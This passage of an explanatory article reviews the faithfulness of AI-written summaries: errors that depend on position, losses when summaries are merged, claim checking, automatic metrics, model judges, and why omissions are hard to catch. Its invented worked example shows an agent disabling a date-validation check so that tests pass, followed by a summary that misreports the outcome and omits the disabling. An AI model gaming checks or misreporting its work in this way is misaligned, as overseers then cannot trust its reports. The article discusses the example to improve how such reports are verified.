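The other explanation they tested is that a model relies more on its own earlier text, and less on the source, as the summary grows. In Llama, the average attention weights for the final sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, whose long summaries showed almost no late drop, the weights were similar for all three. This difference fits the explanation, but comparing two models can't establish a cause.

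In Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token articles, the last fifth of the summary scored 0.64, 10.3 points below the rest. Of four remedies, summarizing the article in chunks and merging the results narrowed this gap the most, to 2.0 points, and raised the last fifth's score to 0.75. A method that speeds up attention and a model trained to write long texts reduced the gap to 7.0 and 6.5 points, respectively. AdaCAD, which adjusts word choice to favor the source, widened the gap to 15.8 points because it improved the earlier parts but left the last fifth at 0.64.

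The kind of error also varies with position. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) examined two- to nine-sentence summaries of short dialogues. Extrinsic errors mostly occurred at the end and intrinsic errors in the middle, while distortions of a speaker's viewpoint tended to occur at the beginning. Extrinsic errors may be common in closing sentences because these often draw a general lesson. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to end with one or two "takeaway" points. Later bullet points were generally less accurate than earlier ones, although the first three were also weak because they often contained broad opening remarks.

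### Scattered content

A needed fact may be harder to find when most of the surrounding text is unimportant. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) compares two collections that differ greatly in this respect. In 1,049 legal opinions averaging 4,382 words, sentences stating a legal issue, a reason or a conclusion made up only 7.66% of the text but 66.51% of the reference summaries. In 40 computer graphics papers, sentences containing arguments made up 74.14% of the text.

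Eight open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, summarized both collections. The prompt specified a length but not what to include. A model judge then marked each fact from the important arguments as stated, missing or misstated. Coverage is the share of an argument's facts that the summary states, averaged over arguments.

The best model's coverage was 72.5% on the legal opinions, compared with 98.2% for the reference summaries. On the papers, the best model reached 80.6% and the reference summaries 81.3%. Elaraby and Litman attribute the larger gap on legal opinions to how arguments are scattered across these long texts.

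The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the gap suggests. The needed legal facts appear to come from arguments already marked in the reference summaries, which would almost guarantee those summaries a near-perfect score. The comparison also reverses when facts are counted instead of averaged over arguments, with models missing 27.8% to 46.9% of the needed facts in the legal opinions and 34.7% to 50.0% in the papers. The two collections differ in subject, length and how annotators chose the important material, so scattering is only one possible cause of the gap.

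The evidence that omissions outnumber false content is much clearer. In the legal summaries, models misstated only 3.1% to 5.7% of the needed facts and left out far more. They covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even after the researchers controlled for length and position. For example, one judgment in the collection assigned 90% of the fault for a car accident to the plaintiff, and a summary is more likely to include a ruling like that than the reasoning behind it. When summarizing the papers, models tended to neglect claims about earlier research.

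Position made a smaller difference. Across all the legal opinions, coverage was slightly lower when the important arguments came later, with correlations between -0.14 and -0.21, so position accounted for less than 5% of the variation in coverage. These correlations can't show whether summaries neglect the middle of a document, but when Elaraby and Litman traced which source sentences the summaries drew on, they found a U-shaped pattern, with the middle used least.

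### Several documents

When models have more documents to summarize, they mainly leave out more. Belem and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, for bullet points on a particular topic from sets of artificial news articles and conversations. These were built from known pieces of information, so the researchers could list what each summary should contain. As the sets grew from two to ten documents, the summaries included less of the expected information, but for most models the share of incorrect bullet points changed by no more than about five percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, with an increase of up to ten percentage points.

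The study reports "hallucination rates" of 20% to 45% for news and 52% to 75% for conversations. These rates can include faithful content, because the study counted a bullet point as a hallucination if it matched none of the listed information on the topic, even if a document supported it. The researchers read more than 700 bullet points from summaries of two documents and found that most of the errors were points that were too generic or ignored the instructions. Fabrications made up less than 9% of the errors in news summaries for every model. A checker who only compared the news summaries with the articles would have accepted most of the points counted as hallucinations.

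Asking models for information shared by several documents made the summaries shorter but less accurate. The average error rate rose by 10.5 points for news and 4.2 points for conversations, mainly because models included claims that only one document supported. Readers who want corroborated facts therefore need to check that more than one document supports each claim.

Summaries are especially unreliable when the requested topic is missing from the source. For 250 inputs, the researchers asked about a related topic that none of the documents discussed and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway for 79.35% of the conversation sets, and GPT-4o did so up to 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining for 71.08% of the news sets. Most models declined less often as the number of documents grew. A fluent answer is therefore not evidence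 that a long source mentions the problem a reader asked about.

Automatic clean-up helped little. Filtering out redundant or off-topic bullets changed a combined score for accuracy and coverage by less than three points. The most effective method kept only the first five bullets, which raised GPT-4o's score on news by 2.5 points. This makes sense if later bullets are less accurate, but cutting them also removes any needed facts they contain.

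### Summaries of summaries

A source that exceeds a model's context window requires several rounds of summarizing. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the usual chunk-and-merge method:

1. Divide the source into chunks of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens.
2. Have the model summarize each chunk separately.
3. Join neighboring summaries until they reach a length limit, and have the model summarize the joined text.
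4. Repeat the third step until only one summary remains.

In the running-update method, the model first summarizes the opening chunk. It then receives that summary with the next chunk and writes an updated summary, repeating this step until the end of the source. In both methods, after the first pass over a chunk, the model has only a summary of it, so it can't restore a missing fact or check a doubtful claim unless another chunk repeats the information.

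Small losses add up quickly. Suppose that each pass keeps 90% of the needed facts, independently of earlier passes. Three passes then keep:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Chunk-and-merge puts every fact through roughly the same number of passes, while running updates put the oldest facts through the most. If a source has ten chunks and 90% of facts survive each running update, 35% of facts from the first chunk survive all ten passes, compared with 90% of those from the last chunk, which go through one. The average for the whole source is about 59%.

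Losses are unlikely to be independent across passes, because the same model tends to drop the same kinds of fact each time. Suppose that half the needed facts always survive and each of the others has an 80% chance of surviving each pass. The first pass keeps 90% of the facts overall, and three passes keep about 76%, slightly more than the 73% expected if losses were independent. But only 51% of the vulnerable half survives, so the overall figure is misleading if those are the facts the reader needs most.

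Compacting agent histories removes some kinds of content more often than others. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62.0% of general knowledge survived three rounds of compaction, compared with 31.5% of facts about particular events. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that instructions about how to work disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

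Two papers differ on how fast losses can grow. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if the information lost in each update is limited, the total loss grows at most in proportion to the number of updates. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the final task will grow faster than that, because a stored mistake affects what the system retrieves for its next summary. Both could be right, since the proof concerns lost information and the prediction also covers the effects of false information.

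Even a single pass can lose a great deal if it compresses heavily. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) had Claude reduce 2,000 pharmacology facts to a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly, said the information was missing for the other 60%, and gave no wrong answers. The true loss was probably larger, because a summary of that length that stated 40% of the facts would have fewer than four characters for each. Some correct answers may have come from knowledge the model already had, or the 20 questions may have happened to favor facts the summary kept.

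Whether merging also adds false content is less clear. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries were less faithful with either merging or running updates than with a single plain prompt. On three datasets, the summaries made with running updates had no sentences matching some of the middle documents, because the model either kept its existing summary or concentrated on the newest document. But merging was the best remedy for late errors in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

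The results probably differ because the tasks did. Wan and colleagues mostly asked for five to ten sentences from sources that GPT-4o could read at once, so merging added rewriting with little benefit. Yang and colleagues asked a much smaller model for summaries of many hundreds of words, and merging meant it didn't have to write the whole summary in one pass. Neither group measured what its model lost or invented at each merge.

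Giving the model the source again during merging can help. Ou and Lapata tested this with Llama 3.1 models on court documents and novels averaging more than 130,000 tokens. At each merge, the model received relevant source passages either alongside the intermediate summaries or in place of them. The most consistent method selected important sentences from the source and supplied them alongside the summaries. Replacing the summaries with passages raised one automatic faithfulness score by about ten points on novels, but such scores are higher for text that stays close to the source's wording. The intermediate summaries were also important for keeping the result comprehensive.

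Another option is to stop rewriting old summaries. *ConCise* (2026) proposes adding each round's conclusions to a list, so that later rounds can't degrade them. The list takes up more space with each round, and a mistaken conclusion stays in it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when a compressed memory contained only a wrong conclusion, models kept repeating it even after a correction, and switching to a stronger model did not help. The paper therefore recommends keeping the information from which a model could recompute an important result.

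## Checking what the summary says

The usual procedure for finding unsupported and distorted claims has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Find the passages of the source that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
4. Record the kind of error, if there is one.

People, programs or a mixture of the two can carry out these steps. A wrong verdict often results from a bad split or a missing passage rather than bad judgment, as an invented example shows. An agent is repairing a program that handles dates, and its 30-step log includes these entries:

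- Step 3: The agent runs the 216 tests, and 4 fail.
- Step 9: It edits the date parser, the code that reads dates.
- Step 14: It notes that a time-zone setting may have caused the failures.
- Step 18: It turns off the check that rejects impossible dates.
- Step 21: It runs the tests again, and all 216 pass.
- Step 26: It edits the date parser again.

In the other steps, the agent only reads files. The summary is: "The agent edited the date parser, and all 216 tests passed after its last edit. A time-zone setting had caused the four failures. It also emailed the maintainer."

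### Splitting the summary

A single verdict on a whole summary can hide a small error among many sound statements. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), a small checking model passed most summaries when it scored them whole, but caught more errors when it scored them in segments. The example splits into four claims:

1. The agent edited the date parser.
2. All 216 tests passed after the agent's last edit.
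3. A time-zone setting caused the four test failures.
4. The agent emailed the maintainer.

The fourth claim names the agent because "It also emailed the maintainer" is unclear on its own, and the nearest noun in the summary is the time-zone setting. Lost references like this are common. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) combined 14 fact-checking benchmarks and asked a language model whether each statement was clear enough to verify. They discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable, including "This is not considered overpopulation." When a reference is missing, a checker typically answers "cannot tell" or judges a claim about the wrong thing.

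Some claims lose their context when they are extracted but still read as complete. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Evidence that Smith opposes regulation in health care would seem to refute the claim but wouldn't contradict the original sentence. Their program, Claimify, resolves references before splitting a sentence into claims and puts inferred context in brackets. It drops a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. Someone judging a summary should report such a sentence instead, since the summary's readers face the same ambiguity.

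Splitting text into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state and the claim that California exists. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), different methods produced an average of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), different models extracted an average of 14 to 22 claims per article. One false claim lowers precision by 5 percentage points in a list of 20 but only 3 points in a list of 33, so precision figures are comparable only if they come from the same splitter.

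Splitting claims more finely does not reliably improve the verdicts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the benefit varies with input length and checker strength. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains when each part of a claim had its own matching evidence, but smaller gains or losses when it did not. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into sub-questions lowered accuracy because some of the questions led the model into side issues. But leaving claims too large also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted multi-part claims when the evidence supported only one part.

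A reasonable compromise is to separate parts that could be true or false independently, but keep them together when the claim states an order, cause or condition that links them. Splitting claim 2 into "all 216 tests passed" and "the agent made a last edit" would produce two true claims and hide the error.

Automatic splitters usually preserve meaning. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 splits that found problems in 11, including five that slightly changed the meaning. Correcting them barely affected the overall scores, but a slight change of meaning matters when the purpose is to find distortions. A person should therefore compare any flagged claim with the original sentence.

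### Finding the evidence

A checker can search the source for passages relevant to each claim or give the judge the entire source. Searching, or retrieval, usually means converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selecting the source sentences whose numbers are closest to the claim's. Retrieval takes little computation and produces a short passage that a person can inspect.

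The passage most similar to a claim may not be enough to check it. For claim 2, a search would probably find step 21, where all 216 tests pass, but the claim is wrong because of step 26, which doesn't mention tests. The usual sign that a checker has missed evidence spread over distant passages is a confident verdict that cites one passage for a claim about order, cause or comparison. A checker can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound claim because no single passage supports all of it.

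A source can also support a claim in one place and contradict it in another. In an agent log, for example, "four tests fail" could be true at step 3 and false at step 21. Many checkers keep only the best-matching passage, so they accept a claim if any part of the source supports it. A verdict that changes when the checker receives different passages is a useful warning sign. When a claim is about something that can change during a log, the checker should look for the latest relevant entry and for evidence against the claim.

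Giving the judge the entire source avoids missed passages, but judges often become less accurate as the source grows. *LongNovel* (2026) tested this with 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of them containing hallucinations. Some hallucinations occurred when models wrote the summaries, and other models deliberately inserted the rest. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

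| Judge | 16,000 tokens, whole source | 64,000 tokens, whole source | 64,000 tokens, retrieved passages | 100,000 tokens, whole source | 100,000 tokens, retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 83.0% | Not tested | 83.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 68.0% | Not tested | 67.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.5% | 68.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 50.0% |

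Each of the two longer settings had only 100 summaries, so the margins of error are about seven to ten points. GPT-5.2's small gains from retrieval could be due to chance, but DeepSeek V3's fall to the level of guessing is too large to dismiss as chance.

That fall is probably due to how the retrieval test combined verdicts. It divided each summary into short segments and passed the summary only if every segment passed, so mistakes accumulated. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, about a third of fully faithful 20-claim summaries would fail. Reporting a verdict for each claim avoids this problem and shows a reviewer where to look.

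For claim 4, a search of the log finds no mention of an email, but it could have missed one. Before calling the claim unsupported, the checker should go through all the agent's tool calls for anything that could send a message.

### Older automatic measures

ROUGE, a word-overlap score, was for many years the standard measure of summaries. It compares a summary with a reference summary, usually written by a person, and not with the source. If a summary has "all 216 tests failed" where the reference has "all 216 tests passed", nearly every word still matches.

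A more faithful summary can even get a lower ROUGE score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, replaced unsupported names and numbers in machine-written summaries with items from the source. One summary said Ban Ki-moon was elected to a second term as United Nations Secretary-General in 2007, and their program changed the date to 21 June 2011. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, expert annotators judged 23.8% faithful before the changes and 59.5% afterward. But the ROUGE score for all the changed summaries fell from 38.6 to 36.6. The reference summaries came from the BBC dataset described earlier. Journalists often add facts to those summaries that are missing from the article body, so a system can score higher by including the same facts.

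Later measures compared the summary with the source. Many used entailment models, which take two pieces of text and estimate the probability that the second follows from the first. Developers trained these models mostly on pairs of sentences, so they often failed on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, addressed this by scoring every source sentence against every summary sentence. In their example, a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary give these probabilities:

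| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest score in each column:

(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

The third sentence is clearly unsupported, yet the same model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it compared the whole source with the whole summary. The average also partly hides the error, so a checker should look at the lowest score as well. A second version of SummaC learns from all the scores in a column, not only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of news summaries, the best result at the time.

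Scoring sentence pairs fails when a claim combines facts from several sentences. Claim 2, for example, cannot be checked against step 21 or step 26 alone. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their results suggest that better training reduces the need for sentence pairs. With the simpler version of SummaC, one entailment model scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs, while a better-trained one scored 72.1% on both.

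Question-answering metrics were another approach. FEQA generates questions about names and noun phrases in the summary, has a model answer them from the source, and counts how many answers match the summary. For claim 2, one question might be how many tests passed after the last edit. The model could find "216" at step 21, which would count as a match even though the claim is false. In the SummaC comparison, FEQA's balanced accuracy was 58.7%. QuestEval, which also generates questions about the source to test coverage, reached 69.4%. Both processed only 20 to 40 documents a minute, compared with over 400 for SummaC.

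### A stress test on long documents

Many evaluators still use automatic metrics because they take few resources to run and give a single number. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein tested whether that number stays the same when a summary's wording changes but its meaning does not, in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (ACL 2026).

They tested six metrics:

- SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv, the two versions of SummaC described above.
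- BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the summary from the source.
- AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports each sentence.
- UniEval, which answers yes-or-no questions about the quality of a summary.
- MiniCheck, a small language model trained to check claims.

The test used 260 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, 351 of human rights judgments and 100 that drew on several papers to answer computer science questions. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, substituting synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, condensing it, introducing equivalent negations and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. The table gives some average scores for the legal summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

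| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Condensed | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

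Negation caused the largest drops. MiniCheck's scores fell from 0.56 to 0.30 on stories and from 0.32 to 0.19 on computer science. But the negated rewrites did not always keep the original meaning. For example, a statement that generating "high-fidelity" training data can be "prohibitively expensive" became one that "low-fidelity" data is "prohibitively inexpensive". A separate entailment model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of negated sentences, compared with at most about 5% for any other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues argue that negated sentences can look contradictory individually even when the summary's meaning is intact. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell how many of the lower scores were correct.

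The paraphrasing results are therefore stronger evidence. The entailment model found contradictions in only 0.4% of paraphrased legal sentences, yet AlignScore fell by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12. Adding an unrelated source sentence raised the scores of five of the six metrics. Ranking legal summaries by these scores could reward copied wording.

Broad claims that resembled many parts of a legal judgment or story also scored lower, particularly with AlignScore and BARTScore. The evidence for such claims is often scattered. In computer science, broad claims tended to score higher, possibly because several papers repeated the same fact.

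Giving the metrics more context generally raised their scores. AlignScore averaged 0.36 with only the best-matching sentence from a judgment, and 0.64 when two sentences on either side were included. This increase would be expected if most of the human-written summaries were faithful, but the study has no labels to confirm that they were. The study also did not test whether the metrics catch real errors, since the rewrites were supposed to be sound.

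### Model judges and human readers

A model judge can combine evidence from several passages and explain its verdict. Current judges are much better than those that did poorly on novels in 2024, but a judge's accuracy doesn't show what kinds of mistakes it makes.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with several decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. The judges received 2,675 model-written answers, summaries and data descriptions with their sources. GPT-6 Sol and one decision model, Perplexity Decider, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. But GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the responses with errors and wrongly flagged 28.8% of those without, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

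The difference matters most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error and the same rates apply:

| Judge | Bad summaries caught | Sound summaries flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 259 | 27% |
| Perplexity Decider | 69 | 29 | 70% |

GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice for selecting summaries for human review, while Perplexity Decider would be safer for rejecting them automatically. Perplexity Decider also cost $0.09 for the whole set, compared with $10.97 for GPT-6 Sol.

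Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the original annotators missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two sets of news summaries. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. But both reviewers had co-written the paper and could read the models' reasons, which may have influenced them.

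Human readers are slow and disagree with each other. Seo and colleagues had two people review each of 344 difficult statements, mostly cases where models had given good reasons for rejecting the benchmark's label. Each statement took about four minutes, and the reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4%. The final review found that 117 of the benchmark's 1,749 statements had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. After the researchers corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers. Small differences on an uncorrected benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

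Adding worked examples to the prompt is an easy way to improve a model judge. When Seo and colleagues added nine, scores rose for 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested.

Even a good judge may accept a claim because it is plausible. In one ambiguous case, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football team, relying on knowledge that a human annotator might not have. That inference was reasonable, but a judge could accept claim 3 in a similar way because time-zone settings often cause problems with dates. A judge making this mistake explains why the claim is likely to be true instead of where the source establishes it. Requiring the judge to quote a passage helps if someone then checks whether the passage is enough to establish the claim. Step 14, for example, mentions the time-zone setting, but only as something that "may" be the cause.

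Judges also reject correct claims. In *LongNovel*, some flagged a sentence and then proposed a correction identical to the original, while others treated a paraphrase or a missing minor detail as a hallucination. Reading the judge's explanation is often enough to catch these false alarms.

### Recording the errors

The record should include the evidence as well as the verdict, so that another person can check it:

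| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the date parser | Edits at steps 9 and 26 | Supported | None |
| All 216 tests passed after the agent's last edit | Tests passed at step 21; last edit at step 26; no later test run | Unsupported | Intrinsic, a distortion of order |
| A time-zone setting caused the four test failures | Step 14 offers this as a possibility | Unsupported | Intrinsic, a distortion of status |
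| The agent emailed the maintainer | No email among the 30 steps | Unsupported | Extrinsic |

Precision is 1/4, or 25%. The repair depends on the kind of error, so the two distorted claims need rewording and the email claim needs to be deleted. A corrected summary could read: "The agent edited the date parser. All 216 tests passed before its last edit. A time-zone setting may have caused the original failures."

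Every claim is now supported, so precision is 100%. But the summary still doesn't mention that the agent turned off the check that rejects impossible dates, which may be the most important fact in the log. None of the claims would lead a checker to step 18. An overall score from a model judge might not reveal the gap either, since all three judges in *C2-Faith* (2026) scored chains of reasoning with missing steps too highly.

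## Why missing content is harder to find than false content

Model judges are much better at detecting false content than missing content. In a 2026 test on clinical notes, eight versions of a judge usually gave a note a lower score when it contained an added or altered statement, but did little better than guessing when a fact was missing.

There are four plausible explanations:

1. A false claim is text that a checker can look up in the source, but an omission leaves no text to look up.
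2. Checking claims takes one lookup per claim, but checking coverage means listing everything the source establishes.
3. A false claim is false for every reader, but a missing fact is an error only if the reader needed it.
4. Summaries often state a fact more than once, so it can be unclear whether a fact is really gone.

All four explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If the problem is the lack of text, marking where content is missing should help. If it is the amount of work, more computation should help. If it is disagreement about what readers need, a written standard of importance should reduce that disagreement. If restatement hides omissions, omissions should be easier to find when the summary contains no trace of the missing fact.

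### No text to look up

In the date-program example, a checker can search the log for the email reported in the summary, but nothing in the summary would lead the checker to look for the disabled date check.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find missing text in a task with few other difficulties. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Every deletion counted, so the models did not have to judge importance, and a simple text-comparison program could have solved the task.

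The table gives some of the models' F1 scores, out of 100, for listing the missing lines and no others.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

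Without reasoning, Gemini averaged 63.6 and Claude 66.9. Reasoning improved the scores but used about 8,000 extra tokens per document, more than the average length of the two versions combined. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

Scores also tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that several consecutive deletions are easier to identify because the model can copy out the whole missing stretch. The scoring may also contribute, since a few wrongly listed lines lower F1 more when few lines are missing.

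For comparison, the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter characters into poems and code changes and asked three models to find them. The models averaged 95.6 points on insertions and 38.8 on deletions. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the prompt told the models that the extra lines were about Harry Potter. A model could recognize such a line in a poem without comparing the two versions.

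Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. A model can give weight to the tokens of an inserted line. When a line is deleted, its tokens remain in the original, but the copy has no tokens at the gap for the model to give weight to.

To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Across all three kinds of document, the marker raised the three models' scores by an average of 41.9% relative to their starting level. For poems and code changes alone, the average score rose from 38.8 to 59.5, closing a little over a third of the gap with insertions.

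The result is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't establish it. A marker shows where content is missing, which would help even if attention handled gaps well. Someone checking a summary also can't use markers, because they would have to know what was missing before marking it.

### One missing fact in a clinical note

The edited documents in AbsenceBench keep the original wording except where text was removed. But a summary rewords its source and deliberately omits most of it, so comparing the two line by line doesn't help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested judges on this harder task, using 500 pairs of clinical notes from simulated consultations.

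The two notes in each pair differ by one deliberate error. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, and the list went through three further model checks. The researchers used the list to repair a reference note until it covered the facts. They then made a flawed copy by removing the main statement of one fact (298 pairs) or by adding or altering something (202 pairs). The listing step appears thorough, since it recovered 646 of the 650 important facts that human writers had already listed for a set of consultations.

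The main results come from 495 of the pairs. Each judge read the transcript and one note at a time, and the researchers compared its verdicts on the two versions:

paired score = (pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

Guessing would give 0.5. The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to ask for a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a note when it had no second version to compare.

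| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
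| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of the designs were not told to look for omissions, so it isn't surprising that they missed them. The four that also checked completeness are a fairer test, and they scored only 0.539 to 0.634 on omissions, compared with 0.792 to 0.939 on added or altered content.

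Without the clean version for comparison, none of the eight designs was useful for finding omissions. The two yes-or-no designs that checked completeness flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of clean ones. The designs that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind.

All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens. The researchers chose these settings to match the cost and speed limits of deployed products, but the settings probably understate how well judges can perform. Two designs tested with a Gemini model scored 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions and 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content. One of them flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of clean notes, which is a usable result. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off, so the improvement may come from either the model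 or the reasoning.

Researchers at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, ran the study. They tested one of the company's own judges and recommend a method they designed, though they released the prompts and verdicts for others to check. They also cite a separate group, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), whose completeness judges did little or no better than chance on answers from medical chatbots. This makes it less likely that the main finding is specific to one company's test.

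### Changing the question

The three choices in the table are ways of telling the judge more clearly to look for omissions. Asking about completeness raised the paired score on omissions by 0.052 on average, asking for a number instead of yes or no raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. Even with all three, the judge could not reliably separate flawed notes from clean ones.

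The company's own judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors. It flagged 16.4% of notes with omissions when it had this instruction and 13.1% when the instruction was deleted. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms. This was the most successful wording change, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes and had a paired score of only 0.556.

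Stricter instructions can also make a judge flag more texts whether or not they contain errors. In one test, a judge checked 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained a wrong statement. Adding a requirement that the text be complete raised the share it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8% among texts with errors, and from 52.8% to 72.9% among texts without. The texts had no planted omissions, and the judge became no better at distinguishing texts with errors from those without.

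The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the judge's mistakes. One new prompt raised the paired score by 5.2 points on the notes used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on notes from other consultations. Another improved on its original by only 0.4 points on new notes.

The best prompt from an earlier GEPA search was more promising. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It scored only 0.549 at first, but the judge had reasoning turned off and little room to write a list.

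### Listing the facts first

When the researchers turned reasoning on, that prompt became one of two methods that worked. The other is a pipeline that divides the same task into separate steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The lists averaged 39 facts.
2. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
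3. The judge checks whether each remaining fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Notes with critical omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

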